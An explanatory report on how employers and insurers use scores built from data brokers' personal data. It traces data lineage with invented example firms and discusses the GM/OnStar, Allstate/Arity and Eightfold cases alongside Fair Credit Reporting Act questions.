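# Using scores built from data brokers' personal data in hiring and insurance

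## What data brokers sell and how a purchased score reaches a decision

Data brokers are companies that collect or buy personal data about people who are not their customers and sell it, or products made from it. Their buyers include employers choosing whom to interview and insurers deciding whom to cover and at what price. Often these buyers want the data less than a score, which is a number or rank computed from data about a person to predict something such as success in a job or the cost of future insurance claims. The company that builds a score and sells its use is a vendor, and it can also be a data broker. The employer or insurer that pays to use the score is a licensee. (Insurance regulators use "licensee" differently, to mean a business with a state licence to do insurance work.)

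California law calls a business a data broker if it knowingly collects and sells the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, counted 522 brokers on the state's register. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has defined data brokers more narrowly, as companies whose primary business is collecting information about consumers from many sources and sharing that information or what they derive from it (quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Data Broker Report Calls for More Transparency and Consumer Control*). A carmaker or retailer that sells data about strangers as a sideline could therefore be a broker under California law but not under the FTC's definition.

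Most brokered data goes into marketing, but the files are large enough to serve other purposes. Of the nine brokers the FTC (2014) studied, one held more than 700 billion data elements and another added over 3 billion each month.

### Records, inferred traits and scores

The simplest thing a broker sells is a raw record, such as a conviction, a job held from March to August, a claim an insurer paid, or a moment of hard braking at 11 p.m. A person or device made the record at the time, and in principle anyone can check it against the source.

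An inferred trait is a broker's guess. FedScoop, a news site that covered the FTC's study, describes this "derived" data as facts that brokers infer from a consumer's observed habits. The FTC found that brokers inferred ethnicity, income, religion, political leanings and health conditions, and sorted people into groups with names like "Rural Everlasting", for single people over 66 with little education and low net worth. Someone can be placed in that group without ever telling anyone what they own. Buyers can also use the same label for different purposes. In the FTC's example, a person in the "Biker Enthusiasts" category could get a discount on a motorcycle, but an insurer could treat the same person as a risk.

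Finished scores condense records and inferred traits into a prediction, as Gueorguieva and colleagues note. A record or a trait can be false of a particular person, even if the trait holds for most people in their group, but a prediction is hard to refute with a single case. A driver with a terrible score who never has an accident does not prove the score wrong, because the score meant only that an accident was more likely. One can judge the score only over many drivers.

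### The main products in hiring and insurance

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes a directory of companies that supply reports on people for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and housing. The directory, *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025), names six of the nine products below. It relies on the companies' own descriptions, which the CFPB has not verified. The bureau also takes no position on whether a given company's reports are "consumer reports", a legal category that carries duties.

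| Used in | Kind of product | Example | What the licensee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Background check | Checkr | A report on an applicant's past, with monitoring after hiring if the employer wants it |
| Hiring | Employment-history database | The Work Number, from Equifax | Employment and income records |
| Hiring | Social-media screening | Fama | A report on an applicant's online behaviour |
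| Hiring | Match score | Eightfold | A score from 0 to 5 for the fit between applicant and job |
| Insurance | Claims history | LexisNexis C.L.U.E. | Up to seven years of car and property claims |
| Insurance | Credit-based score | LexisNexis Attract | A number that predicts claims from credit history |
| Insurance | Driving score | Arity, owned by Allstate | A score built from speed, braking, phone use, mileage and time of day |
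| Insurance | Property images | Cape Analytics | A rating of a roof's condition from aerial photographs |
| Insurance | Prescription history | Milliman IntelliScript | Drug purchases and a risk score for life insurance |

The table includes both records and scores because data brokers sell both. C.L.U.E. and The Work Number are mainly stores of records. IntelliScript supplies a prescription history and a score computed from it, so a life insurer can read either or both. A company that licenses only a match score or a credit-based score does not get the records behind it.

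Accounts of the data behind Eightfold's match score conflict, and an applicant who sees only a rejection cannot tell which is right. According to Gizmodo's *Job Seekers Want to Know What the Hell Is Going On*, the score draws on job postings, the employer's desired skills, applications and, in some cases, LinkedIn. In a complaint filed in January 2026, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik accuse the company of collecting sensitive and often inaccurate information about unsuspecting people. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) adds that the complaint describes data scraped from social media profiles, and lists Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among Eightfold's customers. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says that it works with data that candidates share or customers provide.

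### From a source to a decision

Two invented firms illustrate the sequence. Tarnbrook Stores, a retail employer, has 10,000 applicants, and a vendor scores each of them from 0 to 5. Corrie Mutual, a car insurer, has 100,000 policies and buys a driving score for each from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer driving.

Corrie's score starts with driving data. A phone app or the car itself logs when each trip started, how far and how fast the car went, and how sharply it braked. The app's publisher or the carmaker passes the log to a broker, as General Motors did with its customers' driving data. The broker may hold other records that seem to concern the same driver, such as an address, a traffic violation or a second phone, and must decide which of them belong together. This step, called record linkage, is the first to use machine learning. A model compares names, addresses, birth dates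 and device numbers and estimates the probability that two records describe the same person. The broker merges pairs whose probability is above some threshold. A low threshold may combine the records of two people called Maria Lopez who live in the same building, while a high one may leave a Maria Lopez who moves house with two files.

The data also has gaps. A phone's log shows that a car braked hard, but not directly whether the phone's owner was driving or was a passenger. A second model can estimate which is more likely from patterns in other trips, much as brokers estimate an unknown income from the incomes of people with similar addresses and purchases. Unless the broker labels the value as an estimate, later users of the file will take it for a recorded fact.

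The third use is scoring. The vendor takes a large group of past drivers whose claims it knows, and an algorithm searches for the combination of inputs that best separates those who had accidents from those who did not. The vendor then applies the resulting formula to new drivers and converts its output to the 0–100 scale. The formula can be as simple as a linear regression, which not everyone would call artificial intelligence because it only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

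When a customer asks Corrie for a quote, Corrie's system sends the vendor a name, an address and a date of birth. The vendor searches for a matching file, which is record linkage again. If it picks the wrong file, the customer gets a score correctly computed from someone else's data. The vendor then runs the model on the file and returns a number, say 62. Corrie looks up 62 in its own pricing rules and adjusts the premium.

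Tarnbrook supplies more of the material itself, sending the vendor a job description and the applications. The vendor adds whatever else it holds or infers about each applicant and returns a ranked list. Recruiters may read the list from the top, or software may reject everyone below a cut-off. *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that the Eightfold plaintiffs allege employers filtered candidates by score before any human review. The employer chooses the cut-off, so an applicant with a 3 might get an interview at Tarnbrook and a rejection from another employer using the same vendor.

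Even a company that seems only to deliver data can change it. The minutes in *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, include an example from a Nevada regulator. A vendor compiled drivers' traffic violations from government sources. States differ on which violations an insurer may charge for, but the vendor had not applied those differences. An insurer that relied on the list could therefore charge a driver for a violation that state law required it to ignore, even if every violation listed was genuine.

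### How many employers and insurers use these tools

No survey measures the use of purchased scores specifically. The available figures measure the use of artificial intelligence (AI), so they include other tools, such as chatbots and scheduling software, and may leave out purchased scores that come from a simple formula.

SHRM, a professional association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% worked in organisations that use AI in HR and 27% in organisations that use it in recruiting. Among extra-large organisations, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Gizmodo cites the World Economic Forum for a much higher figure, that roughly 88% of companies use some form of AI in initial screening. Company size alone cannot explain the difference, since even SHRM's largest employers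 fall well short of 88% for the whole of HR. SHRM's figure is the safer guide, but it probably still overstates the use of scoring, because much of the AI use it counts is routine work such as reading CVs into a database and booking interviews.

In insurance regulators' surveys published between 2022 and 2025 and collected in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, 88% of 193 car insurers, 70% of 194 home insurers, 58% of 161 life insurers and 92% of 93 health insurers said that they used AI, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. These shares include insurers that only planned to explore AI; among health insurers, 84% already used it (NAIC, 2025). For home insurers, *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI, or are interested* (Hilton, 2023) reported 47% for underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone) and 35% for rating (setting the price). The older surveys probably understate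 present use. In April 2026 AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, reported that 41% of more than 150 insurers and underwriting agencies were actively using AI across their core business.

According to the regulators' surveys, car and home insurers mostly built their pricing and underwriting models in-house, but an in-house model can still use a purchased score as an input, as Corrie's pricing rules do. An insurer can therefore truthfully report that it built its own model even when part of every price depends on a score it cannot recompute.

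### Why the licensee cannot see inside

People call a scoring system a black box when its data, rules or reasons are hidden from those who rely on it or are scored by it. This has four separate causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

Secrecy is the most familiar reason these scores are hard to examine. Vendors make their money from their formulas, so they have good reason to hide them from competitors and from customers who might copy them. Regulators meet the same reluctance. According to NAIC minutes, Colorado's insurance department asked a large third-party company for information that the department considered customary, and the company did not provide it. The company did so soon after the department drafted a bulletin telling insurers that they could no longer use it. The law can require some disclosure to regulators. NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting*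 (2025), a chart of state rules, includes a requirement to file credit-scoring models with the insurance department.

A model can be too complex to explain easily even when the vendor discloses all of it. Suppose Corrie's vendor handed over its whole model, and it consisted of 800 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about braking, mileage and time of day, and the software adds the trees' answers together. Corrie's analysts could read every branch and still be unable to say in a sentence why one driver got 62 and her neighbour 71. They could run experiments on the model, but what an outsider can learn that way is also limited. They would not have this trouble with a regression with ten inputs, so this cause of opacity depends on the vendor's choice of method.

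Even the vendor may not know where its data originated. Seven of the nine brokers in the FTC's study had shared information with another broker in the same study, and data often passed through several layers of brokers. A vendor at the end of such a chain knows who sold it a record but may not know who first recorded the information, when, or why, in which case it cannot tell Corrie. In December 2025 an NAIC working group drafted a framework that would have data vendors document an auditable "data lineage", a trail from each item back to its source, which suggests that vendors do not routinely have one. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) described the plan in March 2026 as a proposal for a registry of vendors.

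The last cause is how licensees order scores. Corrie sends a few identifying details, and the vendor adds everything that the model uses. Credit-based insurance scores work similarly. The consumer brochure *Understanding How Insurers Use Credit Information* advises people whose credit history an insurer cannot find to make sure that the insurer has their correct name, address, social security number and birth date. Those details are used to find the file, which stays with the company that keeps it. After a year Corrie may have 100,000 scores in its database but none of the braking records behind them. It cannot look for a wrong entry or ask what the score would have been with one fewer night trip, because it can change only the identifying details in its request. Tarnbrook is somewhat better placed because it holds the applications, but it does not see what the vendor added to them.

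## Tracing where the data behind a score came from

A licensee that cannot inspect a score can still ask where the score's inputs came from. Tracing means working backwards from the score to the device, form or person that produced each input. The licensee needs a complete list of inputs before it starts, because a vendor asked only about "the data" can truthfully describe its best source and leave out the others.

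### Five questions about each input

The licensee asks the vendor the same questions about every input on the list. The vendor can answer some from its own contracts and has to pass the rest to its suppliers.

1. Who first collected it? A useful answer names a company and a device or form, such as "the carmaker, through a modem in the car". Neither a modem nor a phone app identifies the person at the wheel.
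2. What did the collector tell the person? The licensee should ask for the actual screen or form and the dates when it was in use. "All users consented" could mean that they agreed to insurance pricing or that they wanted tyre alerts.
3. Who has held it since? The answer should list each company in turn, with what it received and what it changed or added.
4. When did someone last refresh it? The date of the event and the date of the last update can be far apart. A file that reached the vendor yesterday may describe a car that the customer sold last year.
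5. Did someone observe it or infer it? If a model inferred it, the licensee should ask what the model used and how often its guesses prove right.

Suppose Corrie Mutual puts these questions to the vendor of its driving score and gets the answers below.

| Input | First collected by | What the driver was told | Held since by | Last refreshed | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Carmaker, through the car's modem | "Get feedback on your driving" | Carmaker, broker, vendor | Last month | Observed, for the car |
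| Night trips | Fuel-price app on a phone | The app uses location to find cheap petrol and may share it with partners | App publisher, broker, vendor | Eight months ago | Observed, for the phone |
| Who was driving | Nobody; the broker's model estimates it | Nothing | Broker, vendor | Unknown | Inferred from the phone's other trips |
| Traffic violations | State agencies | Convictions go on the driving record | Records company, vendor | Three months ago | Observed by an official |
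| Home address | Unknown; the broker bought it from another broker | Unknown | At least two brokers, vendor | Unknown | Unknown |

Corrie should first check the estimate of who was driving. If it mistakes passengers for drivers, a customer who takes a taxi home every Friday night will have a record of night driving. The address matters too, even if the formula gives it no weight, because the vendor uses it to find the customer's file. Where an answer is unknown, Corrie should leave "unknown" in the table and ask whether the vendor can supply a score without that input.

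Corrie can also check the vendor's account independently by asking a few employees to request copies of their files from the broker and compare them with the table. Some General Motors customers learned what had happened to their data by reading their own files.

### General Motors and OnStar

In its *Complaint* against General Motors (GM), the FTC traced how data from cars came to affect insurance premiums. GM settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

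The chain began at the dealership, where buyers enrolled in OnStar, GM's connected-car service, on three screens. The first presented OnStar's terms and privacy statement. A buyer who tried to decline saw a warning that this would switch off all services, including automatic crash response. The second asked buyers to accept or decline Smart Driver, which gave people badges and feedback on their driving, together with unrelated notifications about matters such as low tyre pressure. The third summarised the buyer's choices but listed only the notifications, so a buyer who kept a printout would not have found Smart Driver on it. GM used the second and third screens until at least late April 2024.

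In its privacy statement of May 2018, GM told customers that it might share data with providers of usage-based insurance, which sets prices by how people drive, if the customer had chosen a service from them or authorised them to request data. A customer who read this carefully would have expected to be asked for further permission.

The cars produced two streams of data. One recorded the car's position every three seconds from when the ignition came on. GM collected this stream from about 500,000 vehicles at first and eventually from about nine million. GM licensed it to Wejo, a British connected-car data company, and later to Jacobs, an engineering consultancy, for uses such as transport planning and outdoor advertising.

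Insurers' suppliers bought data from the other stream, which came from cars with Smart Driver. It covered hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds over 80 miles per hour and whether the driver wore a seat belt. Each event was recorded with a time, a location, a trip number and the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to the car. The FTC's list of the data doesn't include the reason a driver braked, so a driver who stopped for a child would look the same as one who was following too closely.

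GM agreed in December 2016 to supply Verisk with Smart Driver data, and signed a similar contract with LexisNexis in August 2019. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which the law defines as businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information on people to supply reports about them. They used the vehicle identification number to attach driving events to a named customer, so if the customer's son borrowed the car, his braking would go into the customer's file. The reports typically covered six months, and LexisNexis listed every event separately.

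Many customers learned of the reports only when an insurer sent the legally required notice that it had refused them, cancelled their policy or raised their premium. Some then obtained their LexisNexis files and found hundreds of entries. One customer told GM's customer service: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

While the programme was running, its enrolment screens contained nothing about sales to third parties. An insurer could have learned this by asking for the screens, without seeing any part of a scoring model.

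GM ended both contracts in March 2024 and closed Smart Driver that June. In its statement on the settlement, GM (2025) attributed the closure to customer feedback. The FTC's *Decision and Order* is dated 13 January 2026, though the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the FTC finalised it on 14 January. The order bars GM from disclosing precise location or driving events to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Fortune (2025) noted when GM settled that the ban applies even if a customer consents.

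Other duties last for 20 years. GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares the data, except for purposes such as emergencies and safety research, and it must ask separately for each unrelated feature. The request must state the purpose and the recipients, and GM cannot hide it in a privacy policy. GM must also delete most of the driving data it already held unless the customer agrees to let GM keep it. Customers get no money under the order. When a member of the public asked for compensation, the FTC (2026) replied that it could not obtain any because of a Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

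The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents consumer reporting companies, objected to the five-year ban, arguing that the allegations did not justify it. It also said the ban would deprive people of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the US law on reports used for decisions such as insurance and employment, and would intrude on the states' authority over insurance. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined the objection, warning that the ban would reduce competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers.

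The FTC answered that a ban was appropriate because GM had misrepresented who would use the data and for what. It added that drivers who wanted a discount could still send their data directly to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. This addresses the concern about discounts better than the concern about small insurers, which may depend on a shared database that collects from many cars, while a large insurer can build its own app. But the ban applies only to GM, so other carmakers can still supply such databases.

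GM's customers are also suing GM, LexisNexis and Verisk. They allege that both data companies computed driving scores, sold insurers access to shared databases and paid GM royalties. They also allege that Verisk received the cars' locations, whereas the FTC named only LexisNexis, Wejo and Jacobs as receiving precise location with the driving events. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed (*In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection*, 2026). The judge accepted that location tracking falls outside the communications that federal wiretapping law protects, but rejected the same argument about driving data. At this stage the court assumes the allegations are true, but the customers still have to prove them.

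### Texas against Allstate and Arity

GM's data came from cars, but in January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity over driving data that came largely from phones. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) describes the allegations, which remain unproven. Texas says that Allstate and Arity designed software that other companies could build into their apps, and that Arity paid developers to include it, so people who installed those apps also installed Arity's software without knowing it. Security Boulevard's *Allstate Violates Drivers’ Privacy, Texas AG Alleges* (2025) names Routely, Fuel Rewards, Life360 and GasBuddy among the apps.

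The software allegedly used the phone's location and motion sensors to work out speed, braking and distraction. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, Texas accepts that these readings alone could not identify anyone. The state alleges that app publishers also licensed their users' names, addresses, phone numbers and device numbers to Allstate, which could combine the two sets. This is another example of record linkage, and it means that different parties may have first collected different parts of the same file.

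Texas says the resulting database has data on more than 45 million people, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). The state alleges that Allstate used the data in underwriting and sold them to other insurers. Texas bases its case on its privacy, data broker and insurance laws, and says Arity should have registered under the data broker law.

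So far, the Texas courts have considered whether they can hear the case. A trial judge ruled on 10 April 2025 that they could not, because neither company had enough presence in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed. The appeal judges seemed divided over Arity at a hearing on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

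A proposed class action in Chicago, *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, has gone further. Thirty-nine people who bought car insurance brought 38 claims against Allstate and Arity, and on 3 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed many of the claims to proceed. As in Georgia, the judge assumed for now that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

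The ruling depended partly on what the apps had told people. Life360 had warned that it might share location data for purposes "such as research, tailored advertising, and analytics". Fuel Rewards asked for users' location to find good petrol prices and said it would share the data with partners for personalised offers. The judge read these warnings in the plaintiffs' favour, as covering the running of the app and marketing but not insurance premiums. The full privacy policies may still help Allstate, since the judge declined to consider them at this stage.

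The plaintiffs also allege that the software could not reliably tell whether a phone's owner was driving. It logged bus and taxi trips as driving and, according to National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026), even roller-coaster rides. The judge held that supplying such data to insurers as driving data, without telling them that the phone's owner might not have been driving, could be misleading enough to violate the FCRA. An insurer that had asked whether "driving" was observed or inferred would have found this problem before using the data.

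The judge ruled partly for Allstate and Arity, dismissing the computer-hacking claims. For many of the state-law claims, the judge also ruled out damages based on higher premiums, because the law treats a rate approved by a regulator as reasonable. Fixed damages remain available where a state statute provides them. The judge also held that the FCRA lets a consumer reporting agency supply reports to insurers for underwriting without the person's permission. This defeated state claims against Arity over missing consent to that step, but claims over missing notice survived. A vendor may therefore be right that it needed no permission to sell a report, but still be unable to show that anyone told the driver about it.

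### A payroll record used in hiring

Data used in hiring can have a shorter and better-documented history. The Work Number, Equifax's employment-history database, gets its data from employers and the payroll companies that work for them. For example, an applicant to Tarnbrook Stores might have worked in a warehouse. The warehouse created a record of her job title, start date and pay when it put her on its payroll. Its payroll company sent Equifax updates as it paid her, and the last update added the date she left. When she applies to Tarnbrook, a background-check company can look her up by her Social Security number and put her start and end dates in its report.

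Most of the five questions have clear answers here. The warehouse collected the data, and the payroll company, Equifax and the background-check company have held them since. The record was current while she worked there and stopped changing when she left. It is harder to establish what the warehouse told her. It may or may not have mentioned Equifax in her starting paperwork, and she was never Equifax's customer. She can ask Equifax for her file, and the FCRA entitles her to learn who obtained a report on her for employment purposes in the previous two years.

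The dates are observed, but the job title is whatever the warehouse entered. "Associate" might mean a packer at one firm and a junior manager at another. If a vendor then turns "March to August" into "likely to leave within a year", it has made an inference. Tarnbrook cannot confirm that inference by phoning the warehouse, because the warehouse can only say when she left.

### How models infer personal traits

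Language models can infer traits from ordinary writing, even when the writer never mentions them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how well models do this. In one example, a person complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers associate with Melbourne, and the model guesses the city from it.

The researchers collected comments by 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site. Human annotators first worked out what they could about each user, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. The researchers then gave the comments to language models and asked for the same traits. The best model, GPT-4, agreed with the annotators on about 85% of the traits with its first guess, and on about 95% when it could make three guesses. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human annotators.

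The figure measures agreement with the annotators' labels, which were themselves informed judgements, so some labels could have been wrong in the same way as the model's answers. The test also left out traits that the annotators could not judge with reasonable confidence. Accuracy on everyone who writes online would probably be lower, because many people give fewer clues. However, the models date from 2023, and current ones are much stronger.

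Even with 85% accuracy, if Tarnbrook's vendor inferred one trait for each of 10,000 applicants, 1,500 would have a wrong entry, and Tarnbrook couldn't tell from the score which ones. A correct inference can also cause trouble, because it may reveal something the applicant chose to leave out.

Location records allow similar guesses without any text. In the GM case, the FTC found that a month of one customer's data revealed their usual trips between home and work. Another customer's data were precise enough to show the car circling a hospital's parking garage. A broker could infer from such a trip that the driver was ill, but the driver could also be a nurse looking for a parking space.

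### Where tracing fails

Resale is the most common obstacle to tracing data. Wejo and Jacobs could license GM's location stream to other companies. GM approved each one, so it had a list of them, but its customers never saw that list. A company that buys resold data may also find that its supplier no longer exists. Wejo, for example, went bankrupt, and Jacobs bought its assets in January 2024. Anyone who later wanted to know what Wejo had done with a particular record would have had to ask Jacobs, which wasn't involved when Wejo handled it.

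The GM order only partly fixes this. GM must ask the companies that received its data to delete it, except where the law requires them to keep it, and may not share more data with a company until that company confirms that it received the request. The company does not have to confirm that it deleted anything. An insurer therefore cannot use the order to determine whether a vendor still holds Smart Driver data and needs evidence from the vendor.

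Pooling data from several companies also makes a score harder to trace. The plaintiffs in the Georgia case allege that Verisk's contract with GM required Verisk to seek similar data from other carmakers and phone companies for the same database. If a vendor trains a model on the whole pool, a Toyota driver's score can depend on data from GM's customers. Corrie could trace every record about the Toyota driver and still not know whose data determined the weight the model gives to hard braking.

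The same can happen in hiring if a vendor trains one model on applications to all its customers. Tarnbrook cannot learn which customers' past hiring choices shaped the scores from a statement like Eightfold's, that it works with data from candidates and customers. Confidentiality clauses may stop the vendor from naming those customers.

Deletion can also make the data behind a score impossible to trace. Suppose Corrie's vendor fitted its formula to 200,000 past drivers, 60,000 of them GM customers, and the formula takes off two points for each hard brake per 100 miles. If the vendor deletes the 60,000 records, the formula still takes off two points. To remove those customers' influence, the vendor would have to fit the formula again without their records, and the deduction might then be 1.7 points.

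The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models in some other cases, including one in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The GM order has no such term. A vendor could delete every GM record and keep selling scores from a model trained on them. If Corrie asked later, the vendor could truthfully say it held no GM data, so Corrie needs to ask separately what data the vendor used to train the model.

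## Deciding whether a score is a consumer report

Once a licensee knows where a score's inputs came from, it can work out whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to it. If the Act applies to Tarnbrook's match score, Tarnbrook needs each applicant's permission before obtaining the score, and must give an applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it. If the Act does not apply, it does not prevent Tarnbrook from scoring applicants without telling them.

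The Act defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" in terms of each other. A consumer report has to come from a consumer reporting agency, and a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it assembles or evaluates information to supply consumer reports. To avoid circular reasoning, a licensee can start with what the vendor does and then look at the information and its use.

### Four questions about a score

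1. Who assembles or evaluates the information? Either activity is enough if the company does it regularly, usually for a fee, so a vendor that adds no data of its own might still qualify by evaluating what an employer sends it. An employer that sorts its own applications for its own use does not qualify, because it supplies nothing to anyone else.
2. Does the information bear on a subject listed in the Act? The list is creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. Work history and driving habits fit easily. The condition of a roof is harder to place, because it describes a building.
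3. Does someone use the information, or expect to use it, to judge eligibility for a job or for insurance? It need only be one factor. Employment purposes include promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. Insurance counts only if it is mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a score for Maria Lopez's own car could be a consumer report while a score for a delivery company's vans would not.
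4. Does an exemption apply? The most important one for scores covers a report that is solely about dealings between the person and the company making the report. A warehouse that tells Tarnbrook when a former employee left is describing its own dealings with her. A vendor that got the same date from the warehouse is not.

Corrie's driving score is a consumer report under this test. Its vendor collects data on trips and braking from carmakers and app publishers and had no dealings with the drivers. Driving habits are personal characteristics, and insurers buy the score to underwrite personal policies. If Corrie collected the data through its own app and computed its own score, no other company would be supplying a report, and the FCRA would probably not apply.

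The vendor's use of artificial intelligence makes no difference. FCRA duties can apply whether a recruiter, a set of rules or a machine-learning model makes the decision, according to a commentary published by Bloomberg Government in April 2026.

### Four hiring tools

Hiring tools are harder to classify than driving scores, because applicants supply much of the data themselves.

Suppose Tarnbrook buys software that ranks only the CVs it receives, using rules that Tarnbrook writes, such as two points for shop experience and one for being free at weekends. The ranking is very unlikely to be a consumer report, because Tarnbrook is using the software as a tool to evaluate its own applicants. *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) supports this. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, licensed software that lenders used to assess borrowers. The federal appeals court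 for California and other western states held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders did the assembling and evaluating.

Now suppose the vendor looks up each applicant on LinkedIn, buys her employment history from a broker and adds both to her CV before scoring her. This score is very likely a consumer report, because the vendor is assembling information about her from outside sources and Tarnbrook will use the result to decide whether to interview her. The exemption does not apply, because the information does not come solely from the vendor's own dealings with her.

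A tool that scores only the submitted CV, but with a model trained on other employers' applicants, is the hardest to classify, and the text of the Act does not settle whether its scores are consumer reports. The model might have learned from 50,000 applications to other retailers that people with a gap of more than six months in their work history rarely got hired, and so take half a point off a Tarnbrook applicant with such a gap. One can argue that the vendor assembled information on 50,000 people to sell scores, and that Tarnbrook could never have made this deduction from its own files. The vendor can answer that it passes on no information about those people, and that everything it knows about the Tarnbrook applicant came from her own CV.

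Finally, a broker might sell a "reliability" rank for marketing and forbid customers to use it in hiring. A disclaimer is evidence of what the broker expects, but other evidence can outweigh it. In 2013 the FTC took action against Filiquarian Publishing, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. The company disclaimed employment screening in its terms but suggested it in its advertisements. A broker that markets to recruiters is in a similar position. One that checks how its customers use the rank and cuts off those who break the rules has a much better argument that the rank is not a consumer report. If Tarnbrook used the rank in hiring anyway, it would be breaking its contract, and an applicant could argue that this use made the rank a consumer report whatever the broker expected.

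### The withdrawn federal guidance

In October 2024 the CFPB addressed training data and outside data in a circular, which tells other enforcers how the bureau reads the law. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which Outten & Golden and Towards Justice filed against Eightfold, quotes two of the circular's conclusions. A company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. It could also be doing so if it produces scores using data from any source other than the employer receiving them, including public sources and its other customers. On this reading, the tool that adds LinkedIn data and the tool trained on other retailers' applicants could both produce consumer reports.

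A rule on data brokers that the CFPB proposed in December 2024 would have gone further. A company that sold information about people's credit history, credit scores, debt payments or income would generally have become a consumer reporting agency, however its customers used the information. Other kinds of data would have become a consumer report if a customer actually used them to judge eligibility, even if the broker had not expected that use. Tarnbrook's misuse of a marketing rank would therefore have brought the broker under the Act.

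The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, under a new administration. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, points out that rescinding guidance does not change the statute. Congress wrote the definitions, the circular was one agency's reading of them, and the proposed rule never took effect, so a score that met the definitions in 2024 still meets them.

Now that the CFPB has withdrawn the circular, it is unlikely to bring a case based on the circular's reasoning, and a judge may give that reasoning little weight. But applicants can still sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the FTC and the states can still enforce it.

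### Kistler v. Eightfold

The court hearing *Kistler v. Eightfold* is likely to be the first to decide how the definitions apply to an AI match score. The parties disagree mainly about which of the tools described above Eightfold sells.

Erin Kistler has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs, through a page whose web address contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview. They say nobody told them a report would be made, asked their permission or let them check it. The speed of Bhaumik's rejection fits the theory that her score caused it, but Microsoft could have had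 another reason.

The plaintiffs sued only Eightfold, in a California state court, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court. They want to represent everyone in the United States who applied for a job and was scored by Eightfold's tools.

Outten & Golden and Towards Justice base their account of the scoring on a post by an Eightfold engineer. A language model first compares the job with the applicant's profile by meaning, so a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer can be matched as having similar abilities. The system then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, her similarity to people who have done well in the job, and the chance that she would join such a company. Another model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines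 these features into a match score, given in half-point steps.

The plaintiffs' argument runs as follows.

1. Eightfold assembles and evaluates information about applicants. The plaintiffs quote marketing material in which the company describes analysing data from career sites, job boards, LinkedIn and GitHub. They also cite its privacy policy, which they say lists LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources for candidate profiles. These documents are good evidence for the premise. The plaintiffs have less support for their claim that Eightfold used their location data and device activity, which they make "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they have reason to believe but cannot yet prove.
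2. The information bears on personal characteristics. Eightfold's privacy policy covers inferences about a person's behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The plaintiffs also allege that the company labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).
3. Employers use the score in hiring. Eightfold sells it for that purpose, so the plaintiffs do not have to show at this step that any employer rejected them because of it.
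4. The score is therefore a consumer report, and Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. This follows from the other premises only if no exemption applies.
5. A consumer reporting agency may supply a report for hiring only after the employer certifies that it has told the applicant and obtained her permission. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold obtained no such certifications. They infer this from never having received the disclosures, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since an employer could certify that it had made a disclosure and be wrong.

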